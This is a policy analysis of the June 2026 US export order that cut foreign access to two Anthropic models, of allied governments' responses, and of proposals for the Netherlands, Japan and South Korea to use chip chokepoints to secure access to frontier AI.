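No published account of the drafting mentions a foreign government. All six signatories and the officials who shaped the text were American. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety that week, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In the agreement signed in Washington, the companies settled how to check frontier models. They signed it during the 17 days when the White House was keeping new models from testers in Britain, the middle power with the most expertise in this work.

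There may be an indirect influence. All six companies had signed the Seoul commitments, whose published frameworks and promises about internal accountability gave them a starting point. Zuckerberg and his colleagues may also have wanted a milder alternative to point to after the EU began enforcing its rules in August, although no report attributes that motive to them. Neither influence would involve chips or data centres. Nvidia, which relies on Dutch lithography and Korean memory, signed and helped recruit the others, but there is no sign that the Dutch or Korean government tried to use that dependence.

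The audits give middle powers a modest opening. The published commitments do not require the auditors to be American, so British or other foreign firms could compete for the work. But those firms would be working for the companies, and their contracts would give their home countries no authority.

### The UN bodies and the Geneva summit

Countries without a place at the White House have a forum at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel writes a yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report on AI's opportunities and risks. Governments discuss the report at the Dialogue, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, and the co-chairs summarise the discussion.

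Neither body can bind a government or inspect a company, so they produce reports and summaries. These could give smaller countries a shared account of the evidence, much as the UN's climate panel has done. That could matter over a decade, but climate reports have influenced policy mostly where governments were already willing to act, and the United States, which has authority over most frontier developers, voted against the AI panel.

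Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027. It has no foundry for leading-edge chips and no plans for a multi-gigawatt campus, but it has long experience of hosting negotiations between rivals. If the Swiss want commitments as specific as Seoul's, they will need developers willing to sign them and a White House that does not object. They could also ask for a public review of which companies have kept their 2024 promises, which would be easier to get. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi summit produced one.

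## The June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to Claude models

None of the summit texts gave any country the right to use an American model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions 18 days later. In the meantime, Britain asked for an exemption and other G7 governments sought a joint arrangement, but neither effort produced a result before the restrictions ended. This account covers events up to mid-October 2026.

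### Who had Mythos before the order

In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. It did not release the model to the public because anyone who can find such flaws can also exploit them. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

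The countries reportedly included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Canada and India. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which draws on the Financial Times, gives an incomplete list with no Gulf states. 9to5Mac (2026), also drawing on the Financial Times, named Samsung and NATO among the new users.

Anthropic chose partners by how much harm an attack on their software could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Samsung's size probably helped it qualify, so a strong electronics industry may help a country's companies get some access. But Anthropic was choosing companies, and there is no sign that Seoul bargained for Samsung's place.

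The EU was also about to get access. Anthropic met the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, the two sides still had to agree on how to keep the model secure, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency was not yet using it. Some later reports nevertheless counted ENISA among the users who lost access.

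### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Late in the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

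The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic argued that the technique was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that hardly anyone could release a new model if officials applied the same standard to every developer.

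Allied users may not have been the target. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether while they assessed the risks. The United States has no general law that lets the government recall an AI model, but it does have export law. If officials used export law as a substitute, British and Dutch users lost access because that law applies to foreigners, and no concession from their governments would have resolved Washington's complaint.

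### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds that the letter gave:

- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security
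- a rule that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia

The law firm considers this use of both powers unprecedented. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy, whereas this order controlled the use of a model that stayed on its developer's servers. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The rule on military intelligence concerns a short list of hostile countries, but the order applied to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees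 in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

The order also covered transfers within a foreign country. A copy of Fable 5 running in a data centre in Paris or Abu Dhabi would therefore have needed a licence, just like one in Virginia. Hosting the servers would not have given the French or Emirati government a right to keep using the model.

The procedure gave allies few ways to influence the decision. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The State Department, where allied diplomats would normally go first, therefore had no formal part in the decision. There were also no published criteria, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, so no ally could argue that it met them.

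### What governments asked for

Britain asked for an exemption the weekend after the order. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain had a better claim than most countries because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. American officials indicated that they would probably relax the order for the whole world or not at all.

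France hosted the G7 summit in Evian from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries discussed with American officials, mainly Lutnick, a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use the models for cyber defence (Rose, Rinke and Payne, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*). President Macron argued publicly that wider access was in Washington's own interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment. He expected progress in the coming weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*), so the leaders had evidently not settled anything.

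Ursula von der Leyen, speaking for the Commission, also appealed to mutual interest. She said that Europe and America used each other's trusted technology, that their financial systems were interconnected, and that the EU was becoming a leading market for industrial AI, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). The EU then held its own talks with the White House, The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported on 25 June.

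Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, did not publicly ask for an exemption. He said nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who was also in Evian, called for "broad and inclusive" access.

Less is known about the countries with the strongest positions in chips. Japan's prime minister and South Korea's president attended the G7 lunch with AI executives on 17 June, but Stargardter does not report what either asked for. In the Netherlands, Geert Wilders, who leads a far-right party, and the liberal MEP Bart Groothuis both called for less dependence on American AI. The Dutch government was meanwhile lobbying Washington about the MATCH Act. It is unclear whether the Gulf governments asked for anything.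 The exemption the Emirates obtained on 10 July covers chips, and the order on Claude had already ended.

Many politicians concluded they needed alternatives. French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, and France cited the cut-off when it replaced the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Galileo is an encouraging precedent for autonomy, though AI models, unlike satellite networks, fall behind within a year.

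### Whether anyone mentioned chips

In the published accounts of the British, French and EU efforts, no government raised chips, chipmaking tools, memory or data centres as a threat or an offer. Macron and von der Leyen presented Europe as a customer. Von der Leyen's remark about trusted technology may have alluded to ASML, but she did not name the company or suggest that its exports depended on access to Claude. Diplomats may have been blunter in private, and lobbying by Tokyo, Seoul, The Hague or Abu Dhabi could easily have gone unreported.

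It was commentators who made the connection. A week after the order, AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) noted that the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It argued that Washington could not restrict models for long while relying on allied components, and that Europe could gain leverage by hosting data centres for companies short of compute. This was advice to governments, like the calls in Seoul at the time to use South Korea's place in chip production as leverage.

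Allied governments had good reasons for caution. The Commerce Department, which had issued the order, also decides which American tools SK Hynix may take to China and could tighten the rules on ASML. Lutnick, who runs the department, was therefore the official best placed to retaliate against an ally that threatened him over chips. The Dutch also wanted Washington's goodwill over the MATCH Act, which a quarrel about Claude would have made harder to get.

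The way Washington treated different allies is better evidence than the silence. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea hold chokepoints in the chip industry, unlike Canada, but all four countries lost access on the same day and got Fable 5 back on a single later day.

### Why access came back

Anthropic negotiated directly with the Commerce Department from 15 June. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The company also promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt reports of misuse, and staff and computing power for joint testing.

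Lutnick lifted the restrictions on 30 June, on terms between the American government and an American company. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), his letter recorded Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

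The administration also faced pressure at home. Dozens of cybersecurity specialists, including staff at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter arguing that the order deprived defenders of a good tool. Anthropic also could not easily develop its next models while its foreign employees needed licences to use the current ones. Lobbying by American companies had reportedly already cut the period for voluntary government testing in Trump's executive order of 2 June from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

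The strongest argument for allied influence is that Trump met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at Macron's Evian summit. Two days after the summit ended, Trump said he did not see the company as a threat to national security. The meeting may have helped. If so, France contributed by hosting the summit, not through its nuclear power or data-centre sites.

The order in which Washington relaxed the rules is evidence against allies having played a larger role. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 restrictions. G7 governments had used the same phrase for themselves ten days earlier. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the partners were over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The letter also covered foreign nationals who worked for them or for Anthropic, but no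 foreign government. If allied pressure had been the main reason for the change, the exemption should have included at least one ally.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but, at the US government's request, released them only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the process was not quite optimal, and the company described it as a short-term step towards a wider release within weeks.

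OpenAI had not received an order, and nationality was not the stated test. But a foreign ministry or bank that wanted the model still had to wait for a company and a government in another country to decide, so the effect was much the same. Kessler told Congress in July that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. The government had already used one of those tools on Anthropic, which gives other companies a strong reason to agree to such requests.

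### What foreign users could get afterwards

Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, but accounts conflict on whether foreign users also regained Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that a set of American organisations had Mythos 5 back and that it was still working with the government on access for international partners. The next day it added a note describing access to both models as "restored", which Bove took to mean that each model's previous users had it back. But Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported in September that after 30 June Mythos 5 had been available only to approved American organisations.

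ENISA received Mythos 5 only around 10 September, which fits Techzine's version better. The delay isn't conclusive evidence, though, because ENISA and Anthropic also spent part of the summer arguing over the nature and scope of the agency's access. It is unclear how many of the other foreign partners had the model by then.

| Model | Access outside the United States, as reported by September 2026 |
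|---|---|
| Fable 5 | General sale since 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | ENISA since about 10 September, for defensive use only; other foreign partners unclear |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not available to ENISA or the British institute |
| GPT-5.6 | ENISA has a cybersecurity version |
| GPT-6 Astra | The British institute tested it before release; ENISA had it about a week after release |

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the British institute first, although comparable American bodies reportedly had it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called this a worrying precedent and said the British institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Later that month, the White House put a 17-day hold on the institute's early access.

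The EU has one source of pressure that Britain lacks. On 2 August the AI Act's duties on the most advanced models became enforceable, and the Commission said it would seek access to models if necessary. ENISA got Mythos 5 less than six weeks later. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether the new powers made a difference. Anthropic had made its offer in May, so ENISA would probably have got the model anyway, though perhaps later. The Commission is also planning a European blueprint for using advanced models in cybersecurity, including how to get access to them, which should at least settle the security arrangements before the next offer comes.

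### Whether three weeks was too short

A defender of chip leverage could object that the cut-off ended before any ally had time to use that leverage. Export controls take months to write, as the Dutch ones did in 2023. Withholding lithography machines would also take time to have an effect, since chip factories can keep running the ones they have. A halt in memory shipments would have had an effect sooner, but the South Korean government would first have had to overrule its own companies.

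The allies also had little reason to risk a trade war over a product that was likely to be back within weeks. AI Frontiers judged at the time that access would probably return, and that Europe was not much worse off without Fable 5 because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable and still on sale.

This objection is partly right. The episode is poor evidence of what the Netherlands or South Korea might do if Washington withheld every leading model for two years, which would do much more harm and give them time to act. But a government can make a threat or an offer in a day, and no offer of help on China's chip supply in return for guaranteed access has come to light. The dispute over the strongest models also lasted much longer than three weeks. ENISA waited more than three months for Mythos 5, and the British institute was still having trouble getting new models in the autumn. Throughout that time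 the Dutch were negotiating with Washington over chipmaking tools and the South Koreans over factory licences, and neither government is known to have asked for access to models as part of a deal.

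## Proposals for joint leverage

No government is known to have tied chips to model access during the June 2026 cut-off, but some writers have since argued that the countries holding chokepoints should do so together. Others think this would be a mistake and would rather middle powers adopt AI quickly, build their own industrial systems or negotiate guarantees. This account covers proposals and events up to 6 December 2026.

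### Carnegie's four scenarios

The value of a chokepoint depends partly on how AI develops. According to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), the two variables that matter most are how fast the best models improve and the "frontier premium", meaning the gap in ability between the leading models and whatever people can get cheaply or for free. Combining them gives four scenarios.

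The paper calls fast progress with a large gap "Chokepoint World". One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy, and more compute brings large gains. Developers learn to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Washington keeps its lead in chips and has the motive and means to ration the best models. Allies might lobby for tiers of access, especially for their government agencies, but the public would not get the most powerful systems. Some middle powers' best hope may be a place in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off.

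The other scenarios are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". The names suggest Tiered Access combines slow progress with a large gap, while Transform or Die has fast progress and a small gap. Adopt for Advantage would then be the mildest case, with slow progress and a small gap.

Winter-Levy and his co-authors find chokepoints valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI most threatens middle powers' economic and political standing. This makes sense as a hedge. If the gap between frontier and cheap models is large, a chokepoint may help a country get access to frontier models. If the gap is small, the country can run a cheap model at home but still needs American-designed chips, which a chokepoint may help it get. The advice is hard to follow, though. Their own example of a bet that paid off, Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s,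 took decades to produce a chokepoint.

Tests of Kimi K3 give some evidence of how large the gap is now. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released K3 in July 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers compared its hacking skills with those of the leading closed models. On a simulated company network with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference. Still, the gap was large in hacking, the ability that led Washington to restrict Claude.

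### Adopting AI and hosting it

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that the race middle powers can win is the one to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. This strategy is attractive because it benefits them no matter who builds the models and doesn't require a fight with anyone. It also assumes that the models will stay available, which was more plausible in February 2026 than in June.

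Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that adopting AI can protect access to it, because cutting off a large group of customers costs AI companies more. It also proposes that governments host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access, and invest in the developers once they list their shares. Developers might welcome the data centres, since computing power abroad would strengthen their bargaining position with the US government.

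The June order is a problem for both ideas. It overrode Anthropic's interest in its foreign customers and applied to copies hosted abroad, so a guarantee from the company would have been useless without one from Washington.

Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who has written extensively on this subject, has moved between strategies. His *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* advised countries to build their economic and foreign policy around bottlenecks. In February 2026 he and Ball argued for adoption. After the order, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) concluded that allies were so powerless that Washington had cut them off as "mere collateral damage" of a domestic decision. He now wanted allied democracies to build their own frontier models, at a cost of around $500 billion over four years, according to Reed's summary of an interview with him. That is about $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of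 what five American companies expect to spend in 2026.

By October he had also come to favor industrial AI. His essay "Alliance Engine" proposed that Europe combine its factory data and engineering skill with American frontier models. The economist Cristina Caffarra replied in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that this would lead to further capture by American companies. A month later, in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she also attacked "Europe 2031", a widely read scenario in which Europe declines for lack of frontier models. She objected that its remedy was to accept almost any terms for access, including cheap energy and fast permits for American cloud companies.

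Caffarra is right that a factory built around one supplier's model is hard to move to another. But the factory's data would have some value to the supplier too, and a government could insist on the right to switch, so much depends on the contracts.

### Pooling industrial strength

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns of the danger of dependence, as Caffarra does, but calls for Europe, Japan and South Korea to respond together. It argues that their best opening is in physical and industrial AI, such as robots and control systems, where American companies are less entrenched. China is a formidable competitor in this area, with 54 percent of the world's new industrial robot installations in 2024 and about 2 million robots in operation, 4.5 times as many as Japan.

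Brookings therefore advises against competing on price. Operators of hospitals, power grids, railways and ports may refuse a Chinese controller however cheap it is, because they care who runs the system and under whose law. To create demand, governments would commit a fixed share of their purchasing in these sectors to the group's suppliers and open their tenders to each other's companies. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, 200 times the public money on offer for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories".

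Brookings says the plan needs several hundred billion dollars, but the most likely public sources can provide only tens of billions. It would also still depend on American chips. Noetra, the Japanese industrial AI venture that Brookings wants to build on, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors.

Brookings disagrees with the advocates of joint pressure about chokepoints. It notes that the United States depends on European lithography, Japanese materials and Korean memory, but argues that using these as leverage would provoke the confrontation that middle powers should avoid. It says mutual dependence should instead give every side a reason for restraint. That dependence did not restrain the Commerce Department in June, though officials may not have considered it.

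### Negotiating guarantees

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to seek guarantees of access to AI models like those that protect energy and defence supplies. Under their proposal, Washington would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies before acting, exempt them where possible and offer remedies if it cut them off. Allies could seek these commitments individually or as a coalition. Woodward and Rogoyski mention ASML and TSMC as strengths that a wider bargain might draw on, but do not propose withholding anything.

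The proposal also includes a fallback in case a guarantee fails. Each government would store the weights of a capable open model and have its own computers to run it, though small countries could share regional computing centres. The proposal's cost estimate is tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, which most middle powers could afford. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors to run Kimi K3. If these were Nvidia Blackwell chips, they would need about 150 kilowatts, a tiny fraction of the power of a gigawatt campus, but serving a whole government would take many such systems.

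The fallback, like the main supply, would depend on American decisions if Washington restricted Chinese open-weight models and pressed its allies to follow. In July, American companies were lobbying over reports that it might impose such restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend storing the weights locally rather than renting access to them.

### Proposals to attach conditions to exports

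After the June order, the investor Judith Dada proposed in *The Economist* that middle powers pool their chokepoints, according to guywj's *The Future's Not Set*. No member's asset would be enough on its own, but together the members might gain access to American models and better withstand retaliation.

In *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS* ("Europe must try to compel reciprocity from the US"), the Dutch historian Arend Jan Boekestijn (2026) proposes a trade in which the United States keeps its supply of ASML machines, Europe gets guaranteed access to the best American models and chips, and both agree on export limits for China. If Washington refused, Europe would stop supplying the machines. If Congress made a compromise impossible, he proposes opening secret talks with Beijing and offering some less advanced ASML machines in return for rare earths.

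The most ambitious proposal would use trade to stop frontier development. Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have drafted an agreement to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It would take effect once its members had 20 percent of both the world's GDP and its population. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside a system of inspections, and stop importing AI services from them. Penalties would rise to a full embargo, and members could claim a right of self-defence against the most dangerous research. The inspections could follow a text such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which would halt dangerous advances until development could continue safely.

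| Proposal | What members would use | What they would demand |
|---|---|---|
| Dada | Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese chip equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, British talent and security expertise | Access to American frontier models |
| Boekestijn | ASML machines, maintenance and upgrades | Guaranteed access to American models and AI chips |
| Conjecture and ControlAI | Trade restrictions, rising to a full embargo | That every country accept inspections and stop work towards superintelligence |

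The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have only about 6 percent of the world's GDP and 2 percent of its people. Adding the rest of the EU would meet the GDP threshold but leave the group with under 8 percent of the world's people, so India or several other large countries would have to join. India does not control a major chip chokepoint and wants more American AI, which makes it an unlikely founder.

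A more modest demand would be that developers accept outside testing or publish better safety plans in return for a secure chip supply. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million for research on how middle powers can help make AI safe, including how they can build and use leverage. Applications closed on 23 October, so the results will take some time.

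One of its advisers, Leicht, is also the sharpest critic of the wider idea. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that the Conjecture and ControlAI plan openly states what slowing American development would take, but offers no way to back out and rewards any member that defects. He thinks such plans ask governments to spend scarce bargaining power on a global cause and confirm American suspicions that safety advocates want foreigners to regulate American companies. He also calls using chip leverage "economically suicidal".

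Leicht does not think it impossible, however. In *The Awareness Gap*, he warned in mid-2025 that countries losing out from AI might restrict ASML exports as a "desperation move" to slow it down. On this view, the threat becomes credible only when a country has little left to lose.

### A joint threat, step by step

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could jointly threaten to stop exports used to make American AI chips unless Washington guaranteed them access to frontier models. Each country alone has difficulty meeting the three conditions for leverage that Dylan derived from the ASML negotiations.

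Together they easily meet the condition about replacement, because chipmakers cannot buy EUV machines or most EUV photoresist elsewhere, and Micron could not quickly replace South Korea's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A joint threat would also stop members from replacing each other's supplies, the way American and Taiwanese suppliers helped replace Japan's when it restricted sales to South Korea in 2019.

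| Country | What it would withhold | When the United States would feel it | What its companies would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | HBM | As soon as stocks ran down, probably within weeks or a few months | About $16 billion of sales a quarter |
| Japan | Photoresist, masks and wafers | When factories used up their stocks, probably within months | Comparatively little, because materials are cheap |
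| Netherlands | EUV machines and their servicing | Within months for servicing, a year or more for new machines | Part of the €22 billion a year that ASML earns outside China |

The timings are rough because they depend on how much inventory companies hold. The Korean figure is the sum of Bernstein's estimates for Samsung and SK Hynix in the third quarter.

The second condition, that the United States should lose more than the coalition, is a closer call. Brookings reports that five American companies expect to spend over $700 billion this year, and much of that pays for data centres that are useless without memory. South Korean companies sell about $65 billion of HBM a year. Halting those sales could therefore hold up American spending worth several times what South Korea would lose, but most of that spending would only be delayed. South Korea's economy is also far smaller, so the same loss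 would hurt it more.

The damage would extend beyond the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, so the coalition would have to stop shipments to Taiwan, which had done nothing to provoke it. Boekestijn acknowledges this problem. The coalition would also hurt itself, because Noetra, Mistral and the Korean government all need new Nvidia processors.

The third condition is withstanding escalation, and here Washington could respond in several stages:

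1. Within days, the Commerce Department could order ASML's subsidiary in San Diego to stop sending light sources to the Netherlands, and cancel the licences that keep Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories supplied. In June it gave Anthropic ninety minutes' notice, according to the Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty*.
2. It could then withhold the models again and refuse licences for AI chips bound for the three countries. Brookings, considering American reactions to a much milder form of cooperation, also expects stricter terms in cloud contracts, chip tariffs and pressure through security ties.
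3. At the same time it could offer each country a separate deal, such as lower tariffs for Seoul or easier rules on servicing for The Hague.
4. Over several years it could pay Micron to expand and fund a rival to ASML.

Separate deals with the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea might be enough to break up a joint threat. Washington has already treated the three differently, exempting Dutch and Japanese toolmakers but not South Korean ones from its December 2024 export controls. The first country to settle would probably get the best terms, and the other two would face retaliation with less leverage.

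Cooperation would spread the economic damage, but it wouldn't reduce the coalition's dependence on American protection. Japan and South Korea host American troops and are close to China and North Korea. If the threat works only while all three hold out, the coalition can withstand only as much pressure as its most exposed member.

China shows that the strategy can work for a country that meets this condition. It tightened its controls on rare earths in April and October 2025, and in the truce that followed, Washington suspended its rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. But China does not rely on the United States for its defence, and its government can more easily make companies comply.

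A smaller demand, such as the advance notice and published criteria that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend, might have a better chance. It would require little of Washington, which would then have less reason to retaliate. The three could also offer tighter controls on China in return for access, rather than make a threat. This is the most plausible part of Boekestijn's plan. But time is short, because if Congress passes the MATCH Act, Washington will get most of those controls without giving anything in exchange.

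### Why the holders might not cooperate

The three governments would first need the legal power to stop the sales. Boekestijn points out that Dutch export law provides no basis for commercial retaliation. The EU has an anti-coercion instrument, but he doubts that refusing to supply a model meets its definition of coercion. Japan cited security when it restricted exports to South Korea in 2019, and governments could try the same here, though courts and trading partners might not believe them.

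ASML and SK Hynix would lobby against a cut-off to protect their own interests. ASML wants to keep its customers, SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 customers, and both companies' best customers are American. After a cut-off, both could move work to countries that seemed less likely to interfere.

The countries are also commercial rivals. ORF Middle East has proposed that Japan, South Korea and the Emirates combine Japanese materials, Korean factories and Emirati money to break ASML's hold on lithography. If they succeeded, Dada's coalition would lose its strongest asset. Brookings notes that Tokyo and Seoul have unresolved distrust over technology transfer and that European governments compete to host computing centres.

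Even a threat that is never carried out could encourage Washington to look for substitutes. Boekestijn expects that the United States might develop its own EUV machines, as China is trying to do. The United States would start from a better position than China because it already has the light-source factory in San Diego and funded much of the original research, but it would still need mirrors as good as Zeiss's, which would probably take many years. A threat would therefore be strongest at first and weaken as the alternatives improved.

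### Carney's coalitions and other steps so far

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has made the most prominent case for middle powers to act together. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, he argued that countries negotiate from weakness when they deal with a great power alone, and called for different coalitions on different issues. On AI, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies to avoid having to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies.

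Canada has energy, minerals and Cohere, one of the few developers of large models outside the United States and China, but it does not hold a major chip chokepoint. Fortune (2026) presented Cohere's April deal with Germany's Aleph Alpha as a sign that middle powers were building a counterweight. The deal could give both countries an alternative supplier, but it gives neither a means of pressing Washington. Carney is not known to have asked for changes to any American AI rule in return for Canadian cooperation.

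Carney's example also shows the risks of independence. Shortly before Davos he went to Beijing and agreed to admit some Chinese electric cars at a low tariff in exchange for relief for Canadian farm exports. Trump then threatened a 100 percent tariff on Canadian goods if Canada made a deal with China. Boekestijn nevertheless recommends Carney as an example to the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten.

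The countries with chokepoints have mostly moved closer to Washington. The Dutch trade minister signed the Pax Silica declaration there on 23 June (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*), while the order on Claude was still in force. The EU joined later that month, after initial opposition from France.

Joining Pax Silica may make a separate coalition harder to build. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would bar members from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The likely target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but Brookings points out that the wording is broad enough to cover a club of allies. It is unclear whether the department ever sent the letter.

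The closest thing to a joint position came in Paris on 2 December. Jetten called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise" and said he would raise it at the G20 summit in Miami. Macron, standing beside him, said Europe "must show solidarity when a member state is subjected to economic pressure", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), a Chinese state media article that cites Reuters. Macron did not name the United States or say what solidarity would involve.
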